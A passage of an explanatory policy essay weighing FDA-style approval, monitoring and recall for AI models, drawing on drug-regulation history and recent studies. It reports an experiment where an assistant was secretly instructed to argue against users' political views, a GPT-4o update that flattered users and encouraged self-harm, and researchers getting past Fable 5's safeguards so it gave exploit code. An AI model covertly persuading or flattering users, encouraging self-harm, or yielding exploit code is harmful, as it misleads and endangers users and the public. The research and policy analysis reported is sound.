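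Use was also fairly light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of spending every evening with a companion for a year. A longer trial could test whether more use makes people lonelier by randomly limiting some participants' daily time.

### Persuasion

Researchers know more about persuasion, partly because it is easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

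The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve significantly.

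The AI lost its persuasive advantage when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. This is useful to a regulator because counting and checking claims is much quicker than running another trial.

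In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months.

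These experiments measured the effects of sitting down to a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

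One group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the normal assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of 1,500 dollars a month, these effects would have meant shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. One reason the secret persuasion had less effect is that the assistant seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention it, so Velez and colleagues added economic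 news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned.

Rarity does not explain everything. Being in the secret-persuasion group raised a participant's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an estimate for the people it actually reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

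This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark about basic income in a chat about rent is less convincing than a whole argument. Participants in the secret-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it.

A regulator who relied only on the short experiments would overestimate the danger of this kind of manipulation about tenfold. Relying only on the eight-week trial might lead a regulator to underestimate how persuasive the same technology becomes when a user wants to discuss politics. The trial also covered only one issue and used deliberately restrained instructions. A company could train a model to persuade users or slant its answers on many subjects, though outside auditors would then have more chances to detect this.

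Ethics committees at Yale and Columbia reviewed the eight-week study and declared it exempt from the usual requirements. The participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, whereas researchers from Zurich tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users without telling them. Telling the participants nothing would have made the eight-week study more realistic but harder to justify.

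### Medical AI

AI that diagnoses or treats patients already needs permission in many countries, so its record suggests what approval might achieve for other AI. The American record gives little reason to expect approval to produce good trials. Lunde (2026) examined the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results. Only three devices had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or returning to hospital.

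The figures may miss some trials that companies never registered or that appeared under another product name. Many of the devices also have a narrow task, such as marking a suspicious spot on a scan, and it would be excessive to demand proof that each one saves lives. But an accurate tool can still fail to help, for instance if doctors ignore it or it finds harmless abnormalities that lead to needless surgery. Lunde partly blames the rules, which often let a company get clearance by comparing its device with one already on the market. Companies also have little financial reason to run an expensive trial that the regulator does not require.

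Britain may adopt something closer to a staged trial. An independent commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates British drugs and medical devices, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), health services would first use new AI models under close supervision, and the developer would get fuller authorisation after showing that they worked safely. Monitoring would continue for as long as the models were in use, and the public could look up reports of harm.

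HTN, a British health technology news site, reports that the commission wants the first users to be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, and wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance. The government has yet to respond. Britain's Health Research Authority, or HRA (2026), asked the commission for more clarity on when supervised use becomes research on patients, which would normally need an ethics committee's approval.

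The United States has already begun a pilot that lets about 40 manufacturers offer digital devices for conditions such as diabetes and depression before the FDA has authorised them for that use. In return, manufacturers in the *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, announced in December 2025, collect patient data, report to the FDA and later apply for authorisation in the normal way. The FDA intends to leave out devices that could pose a serious risk.

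Manufacturers can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on ethics committees and informed consent. McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot*, a law firm's guide for companies, lists consent among the obligations they may ask to avoid. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), announcing the first participant in July, mentions waivers for premarket authorisation and for the rules on investigational devices, but not for consent. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questions whether the agency has the legal authority to allow some devices onto the market without authorisation while requiring authorisation for similar ones.

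By late August 2026, four companies had joined the pilot. One, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone from an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*, the patients are people with significant depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Another company, SonderMind, offers an app for the same conditions. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that the app is unsuitable for people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis.

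The FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the devices in the pilot work. The pilot's data may not settle the question, because the FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan in its announcement but does not require a randomised control group. People often seek treatment when they feel worst, and many would then improve somewhat even if untreated. Without a control group, a company could easily mistake that improvement for the effect of its therapy.

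In August the FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which can write text or speak. Its main idea is to assess such devices roughly as medical boards assess doctors (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. The developer would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, perhaps by running the device silently alongside doctors or having it talk to actors playing patients. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that none of this is official guidance.

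### An assistant has no single use or dose

Limbic's voice agent treats particular conditions in particular patients, but a general assistant may write a cover letter for one person and discuss a divorce with another, and each of them decides how long to talk. Critics of the medical comparison can reasonably ask what a trial of such a product would test. In its discussion paper, the FDA concedes that even for medical devices, the inputs and outputs of generative AI may vary so much that the usual testing on a representative sample is impractical (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

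Researchers can measure the effect of having an AI assistant without testing every use. They can give the assistant to one group, let people use it as they like, and see how they are doing six months later. Velez and colleagues did much the same, and most of their participants' conversations had nothing to do with basic income. A trial like this measures the average effect of whatever dose people choose, which is mostly what a regulator of a mass-market product needs to know.

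A trial's average result can hide harm to a minority of users. If an assistant makes nine users in ten less lonely by 0.1 points on a loneliness scale, and the tenth lonelier by 0.9 points, the average change is zero. The regulator would therefore need separate results for groups likely to react badly, such as teenagers or people with a history of psychosis, and the trial would have to include enough people from each group to study.

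Regulators could also concentrate on particular uses, as they do in medicine, and require a trial when a company sells its assistant as a companion or therapist. This would miss people who use a general assistant for therapy even though it isn't sold for that purpose. The MHRA has begun to consider this kind of problem. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes an exercise in which participants discussed how to spot early signs that people were using a medical AI product beyond its stated purpose.

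A harder problem is that AI develops so quickly that a developer can have a new model ready before a trial's results are out, as with the laboratory trial of novices. This is true even of the trial by Velez and colleagues, which was quick for its size. They enrolled their first participants in June 2026, finished the last survey at the start of October and published in late November.

Some findings still hold when a new model replaces the one tested. Hackenburg and colleagues used six models from four companies across their opinion experiments, and AI beat the human experts each time, so a regulator could reasonably assume that the next model will also be persuasive. The results of trials of features such as a warm voice or long-term memory might also apply to later models. A regulator could also require a permanent panel of volunteers, some of whom would stay on the old version for a few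 months whenever the developer introduced a new one. This would reveal common harms fairly soon, although users would already be exposed to them.

The remaining option is to replace the trial with a quick test. Velez and colleagues tried one by replaying participants' earlier conversations with the secret instructions switched on, to predict how often the assistant would bring up basic income. The third of participants with the highest predictions later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the lowest third, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. A regulator who relied on the replay would therefore have misjudged the harm, even though it predicted exposure correctly.

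## The approval decision and the cost of its errors

A trial can measure how much a product helps or harms people, but someone still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm. Every drug has side effects, so a regulator that demanded perfect safety would approve nothing. The FDA calls a drug "safe" when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

### How the FDA decides

FDA reviewers often reanalyse the company's data, according to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived guide to the review process. A medical reviewer might check whether the drug works in a group of patients that the company did not examine separately. When the agency consults an advisory committee, it usually follows the committee's advice but does not have to.

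The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the approval decision as an informed judgement about the particular case, not a formula. Officials consider how serious the disease is, how good the existing treatments are, and how much uncertainty remains. They accept more risk from a drug for a disease with no other treatment than from a preventive medicine for healthy people. Sometimes they also consider risks to people other than the patient, such as those who may misuse a patient's opioid painkillers. An AI regulator would have to do this all the time, since a model that helps a criminal mostly harms people who never used it.

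The FDA can also approve a drug with conditions. It may limit the drug to the patients most likely to benefit, require a prominent warning, or order further studies. For some serious illnesses without a satisfactory treatment, it grants "accelerated approval" based on a surrogate endpoint, and can withdraw the approval if later studies don't show a benefit. Most HIV drugs reached patients through accelerated approval.

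If the evidence falls short, the FDA explains why in a "complete response letter". A company that disagrees can ask for a hearing or appeal a scientific dispute to the next level of management, as FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution* explains, but the drug stays off the market in the meantime. The agency aims to answer such appeals within 30 days, according to FDAnews' *FDA Guidance Outlines Formal Dispute Appeal Process* (2017).

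### Who would decide for AI

Governments would need a large staff to do the same for AI. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the work applying American law to AI, had $430 million in 2023. The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. Many participants in its expert discussion answered the question "Do we need an FDA for AI?" with "No, at least not in that exact form."

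In a plausible version, engineers, security specialists, biologists and psychologists would reanalyse the developer's tests and repeat some of them. Evaluators such as METR could advise in public, and a named official would decide. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, includes testing and auditing among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and would let either government agencies or organisations they license do the testing. Licensed testers would make the staff shortage easier to manage, though the final decision should probably stay with someone who answers to the public.

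The conditions could include a limit on the number of users, identity checks on customers, or a ban on selling the model as a companion for children. Appeals would need to be quick, because a model may be out of date after a year and its developer would lose almost as much from a year-long appeal as from a refusal.

### Proving that a product does some good

In August 2024 the AI Now Institute argued that developers should have to show what good a model does as well as whether it is dangerous. Most AI safety proposals cover only the danger. Any AI system may cause some harm, so a regulator needs evidence of the benefits to judge whether they outweigh it. The institute wants developers to explain how a system works, what problem it addresses and how it benefits society, and it does not accept profit and growth as sufficient measures. It also criticizes red teaming for looking only for weaknesses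 and never testing whether the product works.

A requirement to confirm benefits is fairly easy to apply to a tool for reading X-rays, because the developer says what the tool is for and researchers can check the claim. The makers of general-purpose models seldom make claims that specific. A system may also work well in a controlled test and then fail in an ordinary office. The institute accepts that for some uses of AI nobody yet has a way to confirm the supposed benefits, and that a strict requirement could threaten those uses.

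One could also argue against requiring proof of benefit for AI at all. Nobody has to prove that a novel or a spreadsheet program is useful, because customers who find it useless stop buying it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters can likewise judge the letters. Patients need more help because they cannot easily tell whether a drug worked, since they may recover without it or die despite it.

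But customers can be satisfied with a system that endangers everyone else. A regulator that accepts even a small risk of catastrophe on the public's behalf should know how the public benefits. A sensible compromise would be to require proof of benefit when a developer makes a medical or similar claim, or when tests reveal a serious danger, and otherwise let customers judge the benefit themselves.

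### Two kinds of error

An approval system can wrongly approve a harmful product or wrongly delay a beneficial one. Thalidomide was a wrongful approval in the countries that allowed it, and Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve it spared many American families. Critics of the FDA cite beta blockers, drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease, as an example of wrongful delay.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* is a sequel to Thierer and Chilson's 2023 attack on AI licensing, and responds to Hassett's suggestion that developers release advanced models only once they are "proven safe". It says the FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after Europe, and took up to another decade to approve its main uses. The essay cites expert estimates of thousands of deaths a year from this and related delays, but does not name the studies.

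A later trial shows roughly where such numbers come from. The American Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial randomly gave propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 people who had survived a heart attack. After about two years, 7.2 percent of the propranolol group had died, compared with 9.8 percent of the placebo group. If 300,000 people a year survived a heart attack and all of them took the drug, the number of deaths avoided in each year's group would be

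300,000 × (0.098 − 0.072) = 7,800.

The estimate is plausible, but blaming the FDA for all these deaths requires two more assumptions. The first is that every survivor would have received the drug, though some could not have tolerated it. The second is about when the evidence became good enough. Earlier European trials had pointed the same way, but this trial ended in 1981, so a regulator in 1970 could not have known its result. Faster approval would also have harmed some patients. British doctors prescribed another beta blocker, practolol, which the FDA had never approved, until they found that it damaged some patients' eyes.

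Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Newspapers can find and name the people a bad drug has injured, while those who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it exists. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the American free-market group FEE, says that they lie in an "invisible graveyard". This convincingly explains why a regulator might be too cautious, but it does not show how overcautious the FDA has been.

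Researchers have tried to measure that in several ways. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the dates on which new drugs reached the United States and Britain after the 1962 amendments. Britain had received more of them, and usually earlier, a difference that became known as the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman used the pre-1962 relationship between market size and new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16. But some of the missing drugs would have been useless. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found roughly 1,000 ineffective.

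The cost of development is also hard to attribute to regulation, because companies would do some of the testing even if no law required it. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated the cost at 2.6 billion dollars per approved drug, using confidential figures from ten companies for 106 drugs. The total includes spending on failed drugs, and almost half of it is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public accounts for 63 drugs and found a median of about 1 billion dollars.

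Review is a small part of the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes to develop. In the late 1980s it often took more than two years. A 1992 law let the FDA collect fees from companies in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients had gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from the earlier access, and had lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. The FDA now says that new medicines reach Americans at least as fast as people anywhere else. Wrongful delay therefore seems to be a real harm, but one that a better-funded agency can reduce without giving up its veto.

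### A standard that depends on the disease

In 1988 more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental AIDS drugs. People with a fatal disease may reasonably accept weaker evidence than healthy people would, and economists have tried to calculate how much weaker the evidence should be.

The usual standard allows a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, instead looked for the standard that would do patients the least expected harm. Let *π* be the chance that a drug works before anyone runs the trial. Let *α* be the chance of approving it if it is useless, and *β* the chance of rejecting it if it works. Leaving out the harm to people in the trial, which the economists also count, the expected harm is

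(1 − *π*) × *α* × (harm from a useless drug) + *π* × *β* × (harm from going without a good one).

For a trial of a given size, a looser standard raises *α* and lowers *β*. When a disease is deadly and has no treatment, patients lose a great deal by going without a good drug, so the looser standard is better. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated these harms from American data on death and disability, assumed that useless drugs have side effects, and chose the trial size and the approval standard together.

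In the final version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) found that the best standard for pancreatic cancer would let a useless drug pass 23.9 to 27.8 percent of the time. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the figure was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual standard is too lenient. By this calculation, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. A lenient standard might also encourage companies to submit more useless drugs, which would lower *π* and make a stricter standard better again.

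By the same reasoning, an AI regulator might accept weaker proof of safety for a model used by a closed group of cancer researchers than for the same model released to the public. But patients with pancreatic cancer choose to take the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never agreed to the risk. In this respect the public resembles the healthy people who take preventive medicines, which the FDA requires to be safer.

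### Three more months of tests

Suppose a regulator can release a model now or order three more months of tests. The delay would cost 30 billion dollars in lost benefits, and the tests would catch half of all disasters that cost 10 trillion dollars. If *p* is the chance that the model would cause such a disaster, the tests are worth it when

*p* × 0.5 × $10 trillion > $30 billion,

or when *p* is greater than 0.6 percent. At the 1 percent risk in the earlier liability example, the tests would save an expected 50 billion and cost 30 billion.

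Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer:

| Chance of disaster | Share of disasters the tests catch | Expected loss avoided | Worth a $30 billion delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Half | $5 billion | No |
| 1% | Half | $50 billion | Yes |
| 1% | One-tenth | $10 billion | No |
| 10% | One-tenth | $100 billion | Yes |

Nobody knows any of these numbers for a real model. In medicine, statisticians can often take the starting probability from earlier trials. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) praises the FDA for describing this probability as information from before the study instead of as a subjective belief. An AI regulator has almost no such information about catastrophes. Hinton's guess of 10 to 20 percent concerns a takeover by AI in general, and there is no obvious way to divide it among individual models. The loss figure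 of 10 trillion dollars may also be far too low. If the loss were 100 trillion, the tests would be worth doing at any risk above 0.06 percent.

The harm from the delay is uncertain too. Customers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the improvement. But the tests do more harm if they wrongly block a harmless model, and they are less useful if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model during the three months.

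Passing the tests would not settle the matter either. If the risk was 1 percent and the tests would have caught half of the disasters, a model that passes still has a risk of

0.005 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 0.5 percent.

That is an expected harm of about 50 billion dollars. A model with benefits worth less than that should stay off the market even though it had passed. This is another reason a regulator needs evidence of benefit.

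### Models that arrive faster than decisions

Google released its fourth model in seven weeks in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If each model had needed three months of testing, Google would have finished the fourth before the regulator decided on the first. A review as long as the FDA's usual 6 to 10 months would be even less practical.

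Customers would have lost little by waiting for the fourth model, Gemini 4 Neon. It scored only one point more than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index and cost about 17 percent less per task. A regulator could review a new series fully and then check only the changes in later models, much as the FDA accepts supplements to an approved drug application. It would need to compare each model with the last one it had fully reviewed, because many small improvements can add up to a large one.

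It is also easy to overestimate how much time a delay buys. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Other research continues in the meantime. (The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.)

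By contrast, the group estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that a delay matters most when it interrupts work on the next model. A law that delayed only public release would probably do little to slow the technology, so its value would depend on what the extra tests found. For the same reason, the critics' fear that a delayed approval could stop progress across the economy seems exaggerated, as long as developers can continue their research.

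### Regulatory capture

The FDA's deadlines came with fees from the companies it regulates. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that these fees paid for 65 percent of the agency's work in 2022. The FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports regularly to companies on how it has spent the money and whether it has met its deadlines. The institute thinks this gives companies influence over the people who judge their products.

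Jobs in industry are another source of influence on regulators. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. An AI regulator would have to hire from a few companies that pay far more than a government can, and its staff might hope to go back. It might also have to run its tests on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell AI products.

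Congress could avoid the first problem by setting the fees in law and paying them into the general budget, so that the regulator had nothing to negotiate. The second is harder to solve, because a long ban on taking industry jobs would make officials more independent but would also put off many of the best candidates. If the regulator published its reasons, outside experts could spot decisions that the evidence did not support. Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs.

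### Protection for large firms

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that "paperwork favors the powerful". A large company can hire lawyers and survive a long delay, while a start-up or a university laboratory may not. The AI Now Institute, which is much friendlier to regulation, agrees that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition between drug companies.

A law covering only frontier models would exempt most small firms. For small firms that were covered, fees could rise with revenue, and the government could pay for some of the tests. Fixed deadlines would help small firms most, because they have the least money to live on while they wait. None of this would help much if the tests were very expensive. Developers of open-weight models might never meet a strict standard, however much they spent.

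Deadlines may also make approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the analysis. A regulator that misses a deadline should have to explain why or refund the fee. Automatic approval, which American law allowed before 1962, would reward developers for submitting files too complicated to review in time.

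### Political favouritism

A government that can refuse to approve a model can use that power to reward its friends and punish its critics. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made this worry more concrete. Amodei accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous releases, but wants a defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring the risks of models is so poor, but he still prefers such judgements to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

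The regulator could at least publish its tests and standards before it sees a model, and its reasons after each decision. If it then approved one company's model and refused a competitor's similar one, the competitor could point to the difference in court. Reasons that might teach criminals how to misuse the model would have to stay secret, but a judge could read them in private. A fixed deadline for decisions would also stop officials from punishing a company by never answering.

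American courts have become more willing to overrule agencies. In *Loper Bright*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance, and approval of frontier models would surely qualify. These limits protect companies from an agency that exceeds its powers, but Congress would have to spell out those powers carefully, or developers could tie up each decision in litigation.

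### Free speech

Chatbots produce text, and the First Amendment to the American constitution protects speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for them looks like a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts treat prior restraints with great suspicion. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption software, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

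Supporters of approval can reply that a test of whether a model can break into a computer network concerns what the model does, not the opinions it expresses. This argument is convincing for hacking but less so for political persuasion or offensive answers, where a regulator would have to judge the words themselves. The AI Now Institute suggests triggering review when a product is sold instead of when it is marketed, since marketing is itself a form of speech. Even compulsory disclosure might face a challenge, though courts have been more lenient when companies must reveal only plain facts about their services.

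Prompt judicial review would make approval easier to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to justify a ban and bore the burden of proof. If judges applied the same rule to AI models, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas premarket approval is meant to make the developer prove that it is safe.

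## Monitoring and withdrawal after release

Even a careful regulator will approve some harmful products, because some harms appear only after many people have used a product for a long time. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients developed liver failure, there could still be 3,000 cases among a million later users. A six-month trial would also miss any harm that takes a year to develop.

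### Medicines after approval

An adverse event is any harm that follows treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. American doctors and patients may voluntarily report one to the FDA, but companies must report serious and unexpected ones within 15 days. These reports cost little and can reveal a rare danger quickly. But they can't show how common the danger is, since many cases go unreported and some would have happened without the drug.

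For this reason, the FDA also wants companies to do further studies. Some are legal requirements, and others are commitments the company agreed to. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, 97 of the 110 new drugs and biologics the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one requirement, and 61 came with at least one commitment. If reports or studies reveal a danger, the FDA can have the label changed, add a "boxed warning" (the most prominent kind) or take the drug off the market.

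Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often this happens by following 222 new drugs and biologics, approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32 percent of them had a new safety problem. The 123 safety events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 public safety communications and only 3 withdrawals. Problems were more common among drugs with accelerated approval. They were also more common among drugs approved close to a deadline, which supports Carpenter's earlier finding.

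A later study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covered only the 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them after approval. Most of the actions were new warnings and precautions, a milder category that Downing did not count, so this share is not comparable with Downing's. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Monitoring found these dangers, but doctors had already prescribed the drugs for about two years without knowing of them.

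Follow-up studies have a worse record. As noted earlier, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 follow-up commitments (Moore and Furberg, 2014, *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*). Some studies do need more than five years, but a company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a study that might reveal a problem. An AI developer would be in the same position. A regulator could address this by granting approvals that expire unless the developer delivers the promised study.

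### Who would report harm from AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a "critical first step" towards weighing the benefits and costs of regulation, and points to existing American systems for aircraft, cars and vaccines. Reporting AI incidents is difficult because several organisations may each know part of what happened. Suppose the hospital tool described earlier sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue. The hospital sees the harm and the tool's maker knows which version was running, but only the developer of the underlying model can check whether other products made the same mistake.

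All three would therefore need a duty to report, and the patient's family should be able to report too. Automatic monitoring can't replace these reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Many harms to users would be even harder to detect automatically, because a developer can't see what someone does after closing the chat.

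The reports also need to reach one place. Under the EU's AI Act, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports about the most powerful general-purpose models go to the European AI Office. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that nobody has a duty to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. In the hospital example, the national authority and the AI Office might each receive only part of the information.

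Laws also differ on what counts as an incident. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires harm that has already happened, such as a death or lasting damage to critical infrastructure, whereas California's also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing so in AI. For existential risk, near misses are the only reports a regulator could use. The drawback of collecting them is the volume, because a popular model could produce a thousand a day.

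### Making sense of the reports

A rising number of reports does not prove that a system is becoming more dangerous. The number depends on three things:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported.

If use of an AI system doubles and news coverage makes victims twice as likely to report harm, reports will quadruple even though the system is as safe as before. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend estimating use separately and checking whether harm is growing faster than use.

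They tried this on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Only six of the entries described individual cases, so nearly the whole estimate must come from the other six, which included safety tests and a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries grew sixfold and the number of conversations at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure is a good measure of the danger.

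Changes to models make this harder, since two people using the same chatbot a week apart may have used different versions. Each report would need to identify the version and, preferably, the safeguards and software around the model. The European Commission's reporting template includes the software version, according to Sidhu and colleagues, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, puts more emphasis on how people were using the system.

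With this information, a regulator could first pool all reports about one underlying model and then compare versions. Suppose there are 300 reports in a month, and 240 of them concern an updated version that handled half of the conversations. The updated version then has four times as many reports per conversation as the old one, so investigators would examine the update first. They would also want to read the conversations, which are often very private. Removing names protects users only partly, because researchers have shown that people can sometimes be identified anyway.

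### Taking a model back

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can change or remove it for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than 3 million times a month and that OpenAI cannot recall.

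For models served online, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, describe several steps short of a shutdown. Most have a rough equivalent in medicine:

| Step for an AI model | Closest equivalent for a medicine |
|---|---|
| Block certain users or groups | Limit the drug to certain patients |
| Limit how much each customer can use | Limit the dose |
| Filter answers or remove a feature | None, since nobody can edit a molecule after sale |
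| Forbid certain uses | Remove one approved use from the label |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw the drug |

O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to plan for customers who depend on the model. An emergency service, for example, might keep access when others lose it, or have another system ready to take over.

These steps are largely unenforceable for open-weight models. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests indirect ways to monitor these models, such as watching for abuse of a similar model that the developer still hosts, or checking modified copies posted publicly. These methods might reveal a new kind of misuse, but not how common it is. Casper and colleagues suggest giving people limited access before publishing the model, while the developer can still decide not to publish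 it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a widely used AI model offline, using export controls rather than a law written for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defending computer systems. A week earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary system for government testing before release.

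Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June, officials and the company held several tense calls. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the government asked the company to remove Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details.

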